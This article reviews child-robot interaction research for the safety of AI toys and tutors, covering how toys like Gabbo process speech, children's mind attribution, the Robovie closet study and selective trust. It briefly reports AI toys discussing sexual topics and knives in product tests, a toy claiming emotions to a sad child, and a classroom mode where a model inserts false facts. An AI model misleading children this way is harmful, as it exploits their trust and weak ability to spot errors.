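# What child-robot interaction research means for the safety of AI toys and tutors

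## The devices, the children and how they are studied

Child-robot interaction is the study of how children talk to, play with and learn from machines that respond to them. These machines include robots, talking dolls, smart speakers and, more recently, soft toys that run on the same kind of software as ChatGPT. At a children's centre in London, a three-year-old told one of these soft toys, Gabbo, "I'm sad." The toy misheard, called itself "a happy little bot" and suggested that they "keep the fun going". When a five-year-old in the same study told the toy that she loved it, it gave her a "friendly reminder" to stick to "the guidelines".

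Both exchanges come from a year-long project on talking toys and children up to age five, described in the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, worries that after such a reply, a child who takes her feelings to a toy may get no comfort from it, and that no adult may hear about them either. This is the risk of using a toy as a minder. Gabbo had trouble as a playmate too: when a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it answered that it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) says a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy", and a toy that keeps proposing the next topic contributes more than that 10%. With a tutor, the simpler worry is that the child may believe a wrong answer.

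How much any of this matters depends on what the child thinks the device is, whether she believes what it says, whether she follows its suggestions and what she tells it. Researchers have run experiments on these questions for more than fifteen years, mostly with machines that worked quite differently from Gabbo.

### One sentence's trip through a toy

A generative AI toy produces its replies with a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps followed by ToyTalk, a browser program that children aged 7 to 9 used to design talking versions of their own toys. ToyTalk is a classroom tool and shop toys differ from it in detail, but its steps give a fair idea of how a toy processes a sentence like "I'm sad."

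A microphone picks up the sound. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, found that Curio's Grok rocket and the Ropet robotic pet listened to nearby talk whenever they were on, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Speech recognition software then turns the sound into text. In a design like ToyTalk's, every later step uses that text, so a sad tone of voice is lost and a misheard word carries through to the reply. Small children's speech is hard to transcribe, and living rooms are noisy. In the Cambridge sessions, Gabbo sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's.

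The software sends the child's words to the language model along with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the child never hears. ToyTalk's prompt contains the toy's purpose, character, tone and rules. The children wrote these themselves, whereas the company writes them for a toy sold in shops. Curio, which makes Gabbo, sells three toys with the same conversational core but different personas, one of them a "fearless" rocket. Instructions like these probably contributed to the "happy little bot" line.

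ToyTalk also adds stored memory to the model's input, including the recent conversation and, where useful, passages from documents that a teacher or child has uploaded. To find these passages, it converts the message and each passage into a long list of numbers, treats each list as an arrow in space, and picks the passages whose arrows point most nearly the same way as the message's, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Stored memory can cause mistakes. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with the Curio toys. A girl they call Nina introduced herself to a toy named Grem. When another girl, Ivy, later asked Grem about swimming, the toy called her Nina.

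The next component is the language model. ToyTalk uses a small version of Meta's Llama, which can also use a calculator or search the web. Gabbo contains a chatbot from OpenAI, according to Sim in *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child 'Psychological Safety' Concerns*. The model builds a reply piece by piece. Each piece is a likely continuation of everything before it, and the same question can get a different answer when asked again.

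A content filter may check the child's words, the toy's reply, or both. Curio told CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) that it limits what its toys can talk about, uses layers of filters and refusals, and monitors use after sale. When a filter blocks something, the toy typically plays a refusal or changes the subject. The "friendly reminder" a toy gave in reply to "I love you" reads like text from a safety layer, though a listener can't tell which step produced it.

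In ToyTalk, replies could be changed even at this late stage. To give the class practice at catching mistakes, teachers could turn on a mode in which a second model altered a fact in some replies, for example by saying that a caterpillar ate five apples instead of three. Children heard the false sentences in the same voice as the true ones.

In the last step, speech software reads the text aloud at a pitch and speed that someone has chosen. The toy may not be able to hear while it speaks. Two boys in Dangol and colleagues' study could not interrupt their toy, and tried telling it that it was under arrest. The toy shut down only in response to the exact phrase "go to sleep", so "go to bed" did nothing. One boy complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times." Even a generative toy has fixed, scripted parts, and children often run into them.

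### Dolls, speakers and hidden operators

Earlier devices did not use a model to compose replies. Mattel's Hello Barbie used speech recognition to choose among more than 8,000 recorded lines, as Xiao and colleagues note. An adult could have read every line before the doll went on sale. A voice assistant such as Alexa, which answers spoken requests through a smart speaker, traditionally sorted each request into a known type, such as playing a song or giving the weather, and fetched an answer. Two of the children in Dangol and colleagues' study compared the two kinds of system and preferred Alexa, which they found quicker and less likely to interrupt. The distinction is becoming less clear because companies now put language models into voice assistants too.

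Social robots interact with people through speech, gaze or gesture. Nao, Pepper and Robovie appear often in the research. In many experiments, a person in another room watched through a camera, listened, and chose what the robot would say or do, while the child believed the robot was acting by itself. Researchers call this method Wizard of Oz, after the man behind the curtain.

| Device | Where a reply comes from | Can an adult read every reply before a child hears it? |
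|---|---|---|
| Scripted doll | Software picks a recorded line | Yes |
| Voice assistant without a language model | Software recognises a type of request and looks up an answer | Partly; the templates, though not everything it looks up |
| Social robot with a hidden operator | A person picks or types the line | Yes, if the operator keeps to a script |
| Generative AI toy | A language model composes it during the conversation | No |

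The last column matters for interpreting the older experiments. Researchers who script a robot's lines know exactly what the child reacted to, but those studying a generative toy have to find out afterwards from a recording.

### What changes between three and ten

Three abilities affect how a child understands a talking machine, and all three are still developing at the ages these toys are made for.

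Young children are still learning that other people have minds of their own, with beliefs that can be wrong. The classic test comes from Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*. In the story, a boy puts chocolate in one cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to another. Children then point to where they think he will look for it. None of the three-year-olds and young four-year-olds reliably pointed to the first cupboard. Among children between four and six, 57 percent did, and among those between six and nine, 86 percent. Children begin to think about what one person believes about another person's beliefs later, usually from about six or seven. A child who struggles with the idea of a mistaken belief may also struggle with the idea that a friendly, fluent speaker doesn't know what it is talking about.

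Children also have to learn to tell pretence and appearance from fact. Even three-year-olds can pretend that a banana is a telephone without expecting it to ring. But Flavell, Flavell and Green (1983), in *Development of the Appearance-Reality Distinction*, found that three-year-olds had trouble saying that a sponge made to look like a rock looked like a rock but was really a sponge. By five, most could. Harris and colleagues (1991), in *Monsters, Ghosts and Witches*, had four- and six-year-olds imagine a creature inside an empty box. The children knew the creature was make-believe, but some still wondered afterwards whether something was in the box.

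A talking toy is an awkward case because its character is pretend but its answers about dinosaurs are supposed to be true. Children in the Cambridge study hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it. Children also kiss teddy bears, and Goodacre cautioned that this affection for Gabbo might only be vivid imagination.

The remaining ability is keeping track of one's own knowledge. In *Children's Understanding of Knowledge Acquisition*, Taylor, Esbensen and Bennett (1994) taught four- and five-year-olds new facts and then asked how long they had known them. Many, especially the four-year-olds, said they had known them for a long time. If a toy taught such a child something false, she might not remember that it came from the toy. In *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, Markman (1977) explained a card game to children of about six to eight but left out an essential rule. The youngest often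 noticed nothing wrong until they tried to play.

Older children can be good at testing AI toys. In Dangol and colleagues' sessions, a boy asked for "5.2 sixtillion to the power of 5" and cheered when the toy couldn't answer. About six in ten of the messages that children typed or spoke to ToyTalk tested it in some way, though the children had been told to do this in their lessons.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), from a nonprofit that reviews media for families, states that children of five and under "cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people." The laboratory tasks above don't show that. They concern beliefs, sponges and boxes, and a child might fail them all and still know that Gabbo isn't a person. Studies that ask children about machines are a separate body of evidence. The ages are also averages, and two children in the same nursery class can be a year or more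 apart.

### Ways of finding out

In a laboratory experiment, researchers randomly assign children to versions of a situation that differ in one respect, such as whether the robot names objects correctly. If the groups then behave differently, the difference in the robot caused it. No other method shows cause as clearly. The drawback is that the child meets the robot for perhaps twenty minutes, in an unfamiliar room, with an adult nearby who evidently thinks talking to it is normal.

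Researchers usually use Wizard of Oz control within such an experiment. It lets them make the robot err, pause or sympathise at exactly the same moment for every child, and study abilities that no machine yet has. But it provides poor evidence about products, because the human operator correctly hears a child say "I'm sad". The robots in these studies therefore responded more smoothly than Gabbo, and the children never had to work out why the robot had ignored them.

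Interviews can reveal what a child thinks, but preschoolers tend to say yes to yes-or-no questions and may lack the words for what they believe. The Cambridge team filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo, then talked with each child and a parent during a drawing activity. Dangol and colleagues gave children unfinished comic strips to complete. In one, a toy repeats a child's secret in front of the family. In another, it forgets the child's friends and then offers a paid plan with more memory. The endings show what children expect and fear, which may differ from how they would act. Both studies are small, and the Cambridge children were meeting the toy for the first time, so the findings can show that a kind of failure happens but not how often.

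Home deployment means leaving a device with a family for weeks or months. It is the only one of these methods that shows what happens after the novelty wears off, including whether the child abandons the toy or makes it part of a routine such as bedtime. But parents step in, siblings take over and the wifi fails, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell whether the device changed the child. Conversation logs help researchers capture what was said. ToyTalk, in classrooms rather than homes, recorded 5,405 messages from children and toys over two weeks, far more than an observer could write down, but logs leave out children's facial expressions and what they say to the classmates beside them.

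In product tests, adults buy the toys and try them. Common Sense Media put set questions to three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, and also played with them freely. Tests like this show what a toy can say, but they don't measure what children hear. Common Sense Media rated 27 percent of the outputs in its test unsuitable for children, while only 4 percent of parents whose children use AI toys reported an inappropriate remark, and it concluded that the true rate is "much higher" than parents report. Parents certainly miss some remarks. But the 27 percent is a share of replies to adults who were looking for problems, and the 4 percent is a share of parents, so the gap is weak evidence of how much parents miss. The test accounts also had stated ages of 6 to 13, so the test did not cover children under six, the group Common Sense Media worries about most.

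Methods vary even more now that robots use language models. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 86 studies of such robots with users of all ages. They judged the work largely exploratory, with setups and measures that differ widely between studies.

### What is on the shelves

Until late November 2026 these toys were easy to buy. *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition* (Verghese, 2026), a release from the children's advocacy group Fairplay, reports more than 50 on Amazon's US site and nearly 30 on its UK site. Daily Voice reported US prices from $29 to $499. In a December 2025 survey of 1,004 parents of children up to age 8, 49 percent had bought such a toy or were considering buying one, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026).

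By December 3, Amazon had removed toys from Miko, Curio, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo and other brands in the US and Canada, and it now requires brands to get approval before selling such toys (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). News came a day later that eBay was removing AI toys worldwide (Verghese, 2026, *Breaking News*). Bans on sales in California and New York begin in early 2027. Neither the removals nor the bans affect toys that children already have.

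Miko 3, a small robot that its maker has sold with the line "Built to be your new best friend", is for children aged 5 to 10. Alilo markets its talking bunny from age 3. In 2025 PIRG tested four toys for ages 3 to 12, including Curio's Grok and FoloToy's Kumma bear, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Mattel has been more careful. It said in 2025 that its first AI products would not be for children under 13, according to NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). Age labels are unreliable. Many of the Amazon listings had "for kids 3+" in the title but an age setting of 16 to 18 further down the page.

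## How children come to see a mind in a device

A three-year-old and a ten-year-old may have very different ideas of what the same talking toy is. Researchers study these ideas as mind attribution, meaning a child's judgement that a device thinks, feels, wants or deserves moral treatment. Anthropomorphism is broader and covers any case of treating or describing a non-human thing as if it had human characteristics, including calling a vacuum cleaner "he".

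Studies often mix three judgements that children don't always make together: that the device is alive, that it thinks or feels, and that a person can wrong it. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) questioned 37 children aged 6 to 10 about a "SmartBot", a stand-in for generative AI. Over a video call, the children had watched it write a story about space and make a picture of a dog. Ninety-five percent said it wasn't alive, but 49 percent said it could think for itself and 22 percent said it had feelings.

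### How researchers ask

Children's answers about whether a device is alive depend on the options they are given. Langer and colleagues accepted only yes or no. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) let children aged 9 to 15 answer freely about a robot. Fourteen percent called it living and 48 percent said it wasn't. The other 38 percent wouldn't choose, and one child described the robot as "half living, half not".

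To find out what thoughts and feelings children see in a device, researchers usually read out a list of abilities and ask whether the device has each one, and how much. The scale in *A Robot Is Not Worth Another* covers perception, emotion, intentions and desires, imagination, and knowledge. Children using it rated a human far above a robot, and they rated Nao above Robovie, so a result from one robot may not hold for another. Some scales also combine different judgements in one score. In Langer and colleagues' study, the "experience" score counts being alive along with having feelings and having friends, so the individual answers are more useful than the total.

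Researchers ask children whether it is okay to hit a device, shout at it or throw it away, to find out whether they think a person can wrong it. These answers are the hardest to interpret. In an earlier study of AIBO, a robot dog, 76 percent of children gave it moral standing, partly by saying that nobody should throw it in the garbage. But Kahn and colleagues point out that people might say the same about an expensive computer.

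Their own test was stricter because a child had to say that the treatment was wrong, that it would still be wrong in a country where everyone did it, and that the reason was unfairness or harm to the robot. They asked the same questions about a person and a broom.

### Robovie and the closet

Kahn and colleagues had 90 children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15, interact with Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels with a moving head and arms. A hidden person controlled the robot. For 15 minutes it chatted with the child, showed the child an aquarium, asked for help with a ball that was in its way, and played a guessing game. After the game it asked for a hug, and 94 percent of the children gave it one.

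In the next round, just as Robovie was guessing, a second experimenter came in and told it to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it hadn't finished its turn. "You're just a robot. It doesn't matter to you," the experimenter replied. Robovie said that it did matter and that the remark hurt its feelings. At the closet door it added, "I'm scared of being in the closet. It's dark in there." The experimenter put it in anyway. A 50-minute interview with the child followed.

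| Child's answer | Age 9 (%) | Age 12 (%) | Age 15 (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83 | 87 | 60 | 77 |
| Robovie was right that stopping its turn was unfair | 90 | 100 | 73 | 88 |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| Robovie should get paid for its work | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |
| Robovie should have the vote | 53 | 27 | 20 | 33 |
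| Nobody may sell Robovie | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |

Most children would protect Robovie from an unfair interruption, yet nearly all of them would let someone sell it, so they treated it partly as a person and partly as a possession. In the comparison questions, 98 percent said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet, and every child was willing to put the broom there. Thirty-one percent met all three conditions of the strict moral test for Robovie, compared with 74 percent for a person. Since about a quarter of the children did not meet the test even for a person, it probably misses some real moral concern.

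Individual children's views of the robot's mind also did not always match their views of its moral standing. Kahn and colleagues grouped the children by their pattern of answers. One group of 28 readily attributed a mind and a social life to Robovie but gave it only moderate moral standing. Another group of eight tended to think people should treat the robot well but did not credit it with much of a mind.

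The robot's script limits how far these percentages generalize. Robovie had said that its feelings were hurt only minutes before an interviewer asked the children whether it had feelings, and no comparison group met a robot that went into the closet without protesting. The study therefore shows what children conclude about a machine that pleads, which is still useful for thinking about toys because a language model can easily produce a plea.

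### Speakers, vacuum cleaners and growing up

Few families own a Robovie, but *The minds of machines* (Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir, 2023) compared two household devices, an Amazon Alexa speaker and a Roomba robot vacuum, with the humanoid robot Nao. The researchers showed 127 children aged 4 to 11 a video of about 20 seconds for each device, then asked what it could do and how people should treat it. They scored most answers from 0 (no) to 3 (a lot).

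Factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to rise and fall together, grouped the children's answers into three clusters. The first covered experiences such as fear, pain and hunger, the second covered mental abilities such as thinking and telling good from bad, and the third covered hitting and yelling. For Alexa, answers about getting upset clustered with those about thinking rather than those about hunger and pain. Children seem able to imagine that a speaker has a mind without bodily sensations.

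On mental abilities, Nao averaged 1.19, Alexa 1.06 and Roomba 0.66. Alexa, a voice in a cylinder, scored nearly as high as Nao, a humanoid robot with a face and arms. On moral treatment, however, all three devices scored between 1.84 and 1.95. Children thought the vacuum cleaner deserved about as much protection as the humanoid, even though they rated its mental abilities much lower. This suggests that many of them were thinking about something other than its feelings. One ten-year-old objected to yelling because "the microphone sensors might break". Another objected "because the robot will actually feel really sad." In Duke University's *Kids judge Alexa smarter than Roomba, say both deserve kindness*, Flanagan also questions whether children are protecting a creature or somebody's property.

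All three scores fell with age. The score for mental abilities dropped by about 0.16 points per year, or more than a point between ages 4 and 11. Children under ten also tended to think that a device could choose not to hurt someone, even when it was only doing its normal job. But Flanagan and colleagues detected no change with age when they asked whether each device was more like a computer or a person. Alexa averaged 1.07 on a scale from 0 (very like a computer) to 5 (very like a person). In *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*, children and adults also gave similar answers when asked if Alexa was like a real person. Young children apparently know that the speaker is a machine, but differ from older children in what they think a machine can do.

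Other studies of voice assistants mostly agree. According to Flanagan and colleagues, Girouard-Hallam, Streble and Danovitch (2021) found that children generally thought a voice assistant was smart and friendly, and that younger children were more willing to give it moral standing. Girouard (2021), in *Is the Device Always Right*, reported that children aged 4 and 5 attributed more human-like characteristics to an unfamiliar voice assistant than children aged 7 and 8 did. Children can remain unsure through primary school, though. Live Science's *Many kids are unsure if Alexa and Siri have feelings* describes a Scottish study in which many children aged 6 to 11 thought such assistants might have feelings or make their own decisions.

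Belief in a robot's feelings fades more with age than belief in its thinking. *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, 2025) reports experiments in which children and adults heard stories about a boy who pushes or insults another boy, a robot or a toy bear. A group of 116 children aged 4 to 13 rated the robot's capacity for experiences such as fear and happiness at 1.75 on a scale from 0 to 3, while adults rated it at 0.34. The gap was much smaller for abilities such as planning and memory, which the children rated at 2.19 and the adults at 1.79. In a further experiment with 148 children aged 5 to 10, those who denied that the robot could feel hunger or fear tended to think it more acceptable to hurt it.

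It isn't clear that generative AI follows the same pattern. Langer and colleagues found no significant link between children's age and the human-like qualities they attributed to the SmartBot, and they suggest that the usual decline with age might come later for a system with no physical body. A study of 37 children is weak evidence for that explanation, and older children did attribute slightly less to the SmartBot, though the correlation was weak. The questions may also have been poor, since children agreed with only about half the "experience" items, such as being alive and having feelings, even for the human teacher in the study.

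### Three reasons to see a mind

A child who knows that Alexa is a machine may also think it has feelings. Psychologists often explain such anthropomorphism with a three-factor account by Epley and colleagues, which also applies to adults. The three factors are knowledge of humans, the wish to predict what something will do, and the wish for company. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) uses this account to organise 35 studies of people under 18 talking to chatbots built on language models.

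People know what it is like to be a person but not what it is like to be a toy, so when something resembles a person in one respect, they use their knowledge of humans to fill in the rest. A generative toy has many human features, such as a name, an expressive voice, a life story and the use of "I". Jayathilake and Ma found features of this kind in 19 of the studies. Much of the toy's character comes from its system prompt, so a company can make the toy more or less person-like without changing its body.

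A human shape may not matter much. In ten of the studies, children treated chatbots as human-like although they appeared as animals, a tree or a lagoon. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that coherent conversation alone may be enough to produce this effect, and that making a toy look mechanical may not reduce it as much as designers hope. The similar scores for Alexa's and Nao's minds fit that conclusion. But in Flanagan and colleagues' study, children attributed more experiences, such as pain and fear, to Nao than to Alexa, so a body probably does affect what children think a device can feel. To settle how much shape matters, researchers would need to put the same conversation into toys of different shapes.

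How children see a device also depends on whether it seems to act on its own. Flanagan and colleagues cite an experiment by Chernyak and Gary (2016) in which children aged 5 and 7 met a robot dog. Children who saw the dog act by itself attributed more emotions to it and showed more moral concern for it than those who saw someone operate it by remote control. A generative toy has no visible operator, and nobody can predict exactly what it will say next.

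That unpredictability makes children want to predict what the device will do. If a child can't see why a toy has gone silent, deciding that "it's tired" at least gives her a reason, and perhaps something to do about it. Jayathilake and Ma describe children who explained breakdowns by saying that the chatbot was hungry, scared or dead. But they connect the wish to predict mainly with help that is well matched to the child, such as hints that become harder as the child improves. In Epley's account, uncertainty prompts this wish, so the breakdowns seem a better example.

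This suggests that a toy's mistakes don't necessarily make it seem less human. The boy who complained that his Curio toy hadn't listened to him was blaming its attention, as he might have blamed a friend's. But mistakes can also make a device seem less human. When Flanagan and colleagues asked why Alexa couldn't get upset, a six-year-old recalled trying it and getting only "I'm not sure about that" in reply. In some studies in the review, repeated failures led children to give up on the chatbot.

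The wish for company is the factor toy makers address most openly. Chatbots in 16 of the studies offered some form of companionship, such as sympathetic replies, jokes or an introduction as "your AI friend". A toy can add to this by remembering the child's name and being available at bedtime. The account predicts that a child with little human company will be quicker to see a person in the toy. If so, the children most attached to their toys won't be typical, and an average over all children could hide them.

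The review sorts these features under the three factors but doesn't test the effect of removing a feature. Its studies lean towards older children, with age 12 the most common, and few included anyone under six. Most involved only one or a few sessions. The account gives a reasonable list of things to test in a toy labelled "3+", but the review has little direct evidence about three-year-olds.

### Two views at once

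In eight of the 35 studies, children held two views of the chatbot at once, which Jayathilake and Ma call dual consciousness. A child might correctly explain that people had programmed it and then ask what its favourite colour was. Kahn and colleagues had found something similar with a scripted robot, Robovie. One child agreed with the experimenter that Robovie was just a robot, "but he has like feelings".

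The two views don't always conflict, though Jayathilake and Ma treat them as contradictory. Children in two studies saw a chatbot as something that people had made but that could think for itself. Apart from the word "think", that fairly describes a program that composes sentences nobody wrote for it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that robots may form a new category for children, between the living and the non-living. If so, the children who wouldn't say whether Robovie was alive weren't necessarily confused, since it fitted neither category. The two views are harder to reconcile in a child who knows that people programmed the chatbot and still worries about hurting it.

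According to the review, this double view is the most protective of the outcomes it describes and is largely missing in the youngest children. The evidence about the youngest children is thin, because few of the studies included under-sixes and Jayathilake and Ma assigned each study to every developmental stage that its age range touched. Their breakdown also places some forms of the double view, such as comparing a chatbot with other technology, among children under seven. They don't find that children of that age understand the chatbot's disclaimers, the stock reminders that it is only an AI. Older children recognised these reminders and could predict when one was coming.

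### Are they only pretending?

A child who says that a robot is sad may only be pretending, as she does when she calls a banana a telephone. If so, the percentages above measure willingness to play along. This possibility is worth testing properly because a child who is pretending, unlike one who believes the robot is sad, can stop when something important depends on it.

Pretence and belief should produce different behaviour, which researchers can check. A child who is pretending can pretend about a toy bear as easily as about a robot, will probably not give up much to keep the game going, and can say what is really true when an adult asks seriously.

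Children distinguish robots from ordinary toys. The 116 children in Reinecke and colleagues' study gave the robot 2.19 for abilities such as planning and memory, and the toy bear 0.90. They also thought a boy who attacked the robot deserved about as much punishment as one who attacked another boy, and clearly more than one who attacked the bear. If they had only been pretending, the bear should have scored higher, since children usually play this kind of pretend game with bears. The bear still scored well above zero for feelings, so some pretending probably affected the answers.

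In another experiment, Reinecke and colleagues gave 151 children aged 5 to 10 four tokens each. The children could exchange the tokens for a prize or give any of them to a boy, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. Children who credited these recipients with more of a mind gave away more tokens, as one would expect if they meant what they said. But some gave tokens to the rock. Children gave reliably more to the robot than to the rock, but not reliably more than to the bear. An experimenter was watching, so children may have wanted to look generous. Reinecke and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't rule out pretence, and they suggest letting children give in private.

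At the end of the interview, Kahn and colleagues told each child, aged 9 to 15, that another child thought a person at a nearby computer was controlling Robovie. Eighty-one percent disagreed, although the other child was right. These children did not appear to be pretending, so they really believed that the robot acted by itself. It is harder to say whether they believed as firmly that it had feelings.

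Earlier in the session, while the experimenter was out of the room, Robovie had complimented each child on her "orange" shoes, which weren't orange. Fifty-eight percent of the children didn't correct it. Asked why, 37 percent of those children said they had wanted to be polite or the moment was awkward. One said of Robovie, "don't want to like embarrass him". With no adult there to join in, sparing the robot's feelings doesn't look much like play, though it could be habitual politeness.

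The evidence suggests that schoolchildren, at least, really believe robots think and act for themselves. It is less clear whether children believe robots have feelings, especially the youngest, who are also the most likely to say yes to whatever an adult asks. A useful experiment would let preschoolers choose in private whether to give up something they want, such as by ending a favourite game early because a toy says it is scared, and would include an ordinary doll for comparison.

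### Telling children what the toy is not

An AI notice is a statement by the device or its maker that the child is talking to a machine. How well it works as a remedy depends largely on the information it gives. Robovie's experimenter made a similar point by telling the robot, "You're just a robot", and most of the children still thought that it had feelings. Every child heard the remark, so the study couldn't show whether it made a difference. But *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research in which information about a robot's mechanical nature changed neither how human-like it seemed to children nor how they related to it.

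In one experiment, 144 children aged 8 and 9 met a Nao robot, and one group learned that it lacked particular human capacities, including intelligence, self-awareness, emotions and an understanding of other people. This changed how the children saw the robot. In a later experiment with 276 children aged 8 to 10, the robot itself gave similar information and said that it was a machine. Children who heard this felt less close to the robot, trusted it less and were less inclined to anthropomorphize it than children who didn't.

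Showing children how a robot works had a more limited effect. Van Straten, Peter and Kühne let some of 168 children aged 7 to 10 see that a person was operating the Nao robot. These children thought the robot less independent and less human-like, but they felt just as close to it and trusted it just as much. In the same experiment, the robot described itself to some of the children. This made it seem less similar to them but didn't affect closeness or trust either, so a notice from the robot doesn't reliably make children feel less attached to it. Van Straten suggests in the University of Amsterdam's *Children and robots* (2021) that children may see robots as potential friends whatever they know about how robots work. She draws the hopeful conclusion that designers could keep the benefits of such a friendship without deceiving children about what the robot is.

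For toys, the wording seems to matter more than the presence of a notice. When Gabbo answered a sad three-year-old with "I'm a happy little bot", it said in one sentence that it was a machine and that it had an emotion. The evidence from Nao suggests that "I don't have feelings" should work better than "I'm a bot". Technical words may help less than adults expect. Flanagan and colleagues explained "programmed" to 16 children who seemed unsure of it, and 81 percent of them then said that a device could choose to go against its programming, compared with 49 percent of the children who got no explanation. The comparison isn't fair, because the children who needed the explanation probably understood least, but it does show that a definition alone may not help them.

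None of these three experiments with Nao used a language model or included a child under seven. Nao also kept to what the researchers had prepared. A generative toy could tell a four-year-old at breakfast that it has no feelings and at bedtime that it missed her. To test a notice in such a toy, researchers would have to check what the toy says for the rest of the day.

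## How children decide whether to believe a device

A child who thinks her toy has a mind still has to decide whether to believe what it tells her. Psychologists use the term "informant" for any person or machine that gives a child information. Preschoolers show selective trust in people, which means they believe some informants over others because of cues such as past accuracy. Researchers have mostly used variations on one game to test whether children do the same with machines.

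### A hairbrush and a gobi

*What makes a good robot teacher?* (Young, 2020) describes how Brink and Wellman played the game with 60 three-year-olds. Each child watched videos of a woman sitting between two small Nao robots, one purple and one orange, and asking them to name familiar objects such as a hairbrush and a teddy bear. One robot got every name right and the other got every name wrong. Three-year-olds know the names of these objects, so they could tell which robot was wrong.

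Each child then saw objects that no child would recognise, including odd plastic blobs. A researcher asked which robot she would go to for the object's name (an "ask question"). Each robot then gave a different made-up name, such as "gobi" or "danu", and the child picked the one she thought was right (an "endorse question"). Since both the object and the names were new to her, she had little to go on except how the robots had done earlier.

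A child scores a point each time she picks the informant that was right about the familiar objects. With two informants, a child who guesses will be right half the time on average, which is the chance level. A single child's score means little, because on four questions one guesser in 16 gets full marks by luck. Researchers therefore check whether a group's average is above chance. If children choose among three names instead of two, chance falls to a third. Scores below chance suggest that children are avoiding an informant's answers, not just ignoring them.

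In another version, each child meets only one informant, and researchers count how often she accepts the new words it teaches. They then compare children who met an accurate informant with children who met an inaccurate one. This is closer to the situation of a child alone with a toy. A child might prefer the better of two robots and still believe the worse one when nobody is there to contradict it.

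The three-year-olds in Brink and Wellman's first study preferred to learn from the accurate robot, and those who believed more strongly that Nao could think and make decisions were more likely to favour it. In a second study, 47 other three-year-olds saw two faceless machines that looked like plastic sea urchins and spoke in the same robotic voice after a hand pulled a string. They noticed which machine had been right but didn't consistently believe that machine afterwards.

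A less human-like toy may therefore not always be safer. If seeing a mind in a device leads a three-year-old to pay attention to its mistakes, removing its human features could make her a worse judge of it. But unlike Nao, the sea urchins had no face, never interacted with the woman, and needed somebody to switch on their voices. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

### How human does it need to seem?

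Later experiments suggest that young children judge a device on its record even when it has no face. In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, just over four years old on average, to an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or person. The children trusted accurate voice assistants and distrusted inaccurate ones, as they did with robots. *Preschoolers and competent robot* (Huang, 2023) summarises a Concordia University experiment in which three- and five-year-olds responded in much the same way to a humanoid robot and a truck-shaped one.

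Children's beliefs about a device's mind have a less consistent effect on trust. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, these beliefs helped explain which children trusted voice assistants and people. The researchers did not report such a link for robots, although Brink and Wellman had found one.

A 2021 meta-analysis by Stower and colleagues combined the results of 20 studies to look at human-likeness more broadly. The children were aged 3 to 17 and had all interacted with a robot in person, typically for about 17 minutes. The analysis distinguished social trust from trust in competence. Social trust is the belief that someone will keep their word, and researchers measure it by seeing whether a child tells a robot a secret or thinks it could keep one. Trust in competence is the belief that someone is able and reliable, which the naming game measures. A child can easily have one without the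 other, as when she tells a teddy bear everything but never thinks of asking it a factual question.

When Stower and colleagues analysed the two kinds of trust separately, neither differed significantly overall between more human-like and more machine-like robots. When they analysed both kinds together, children trusted the competence of more human-like robots slightly less, and younger children trusted robots' competence more than older children did.

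Neither finding from the meta-analysis is secure. The average effects were below a fifth of a standard deviation, and a study would need roughly 500 children in each group to reliably detect an effect that small. The studies that compared separate groups averaged 40 children or fewer. One analysis linked a robot's errors to more trust in its competence, which is hard to reconcile with the naming experiments, and the effect of playing a game with the robot changed direction between analyses. The search for studies ended in January 2020, too early to cover toys that run on language models, and it excluded experiments that used only videos, such as Brink and Wellman's.

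### When a robot and a person are both available

Parents may worry that a small child will believe a robot over a person. With the youngest children, several experiments point the other way.

*Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant...* (Li and Yow, 2024) reports an experiment with 120 children aged 3 to 5 in Singapore. Each child watched either the robot Nao or a woman name familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly, and then offer names for new ones. According to Neuroscience News' *Kids’ Trust in Robots vs Humans*, the woman matched her movements to the robot's, and a separate experimenter asked the questions so that children wouldn't feel pressure to agree with the informant.

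Children trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate woman. When the informant had been wrong, children over about four and a half distrusted the robot and the woman equally, while younger children were more willing to accept new words from the woman. Li and Yow suggest that younger children rely more on who the informant is, and that track record matters more as children get older.

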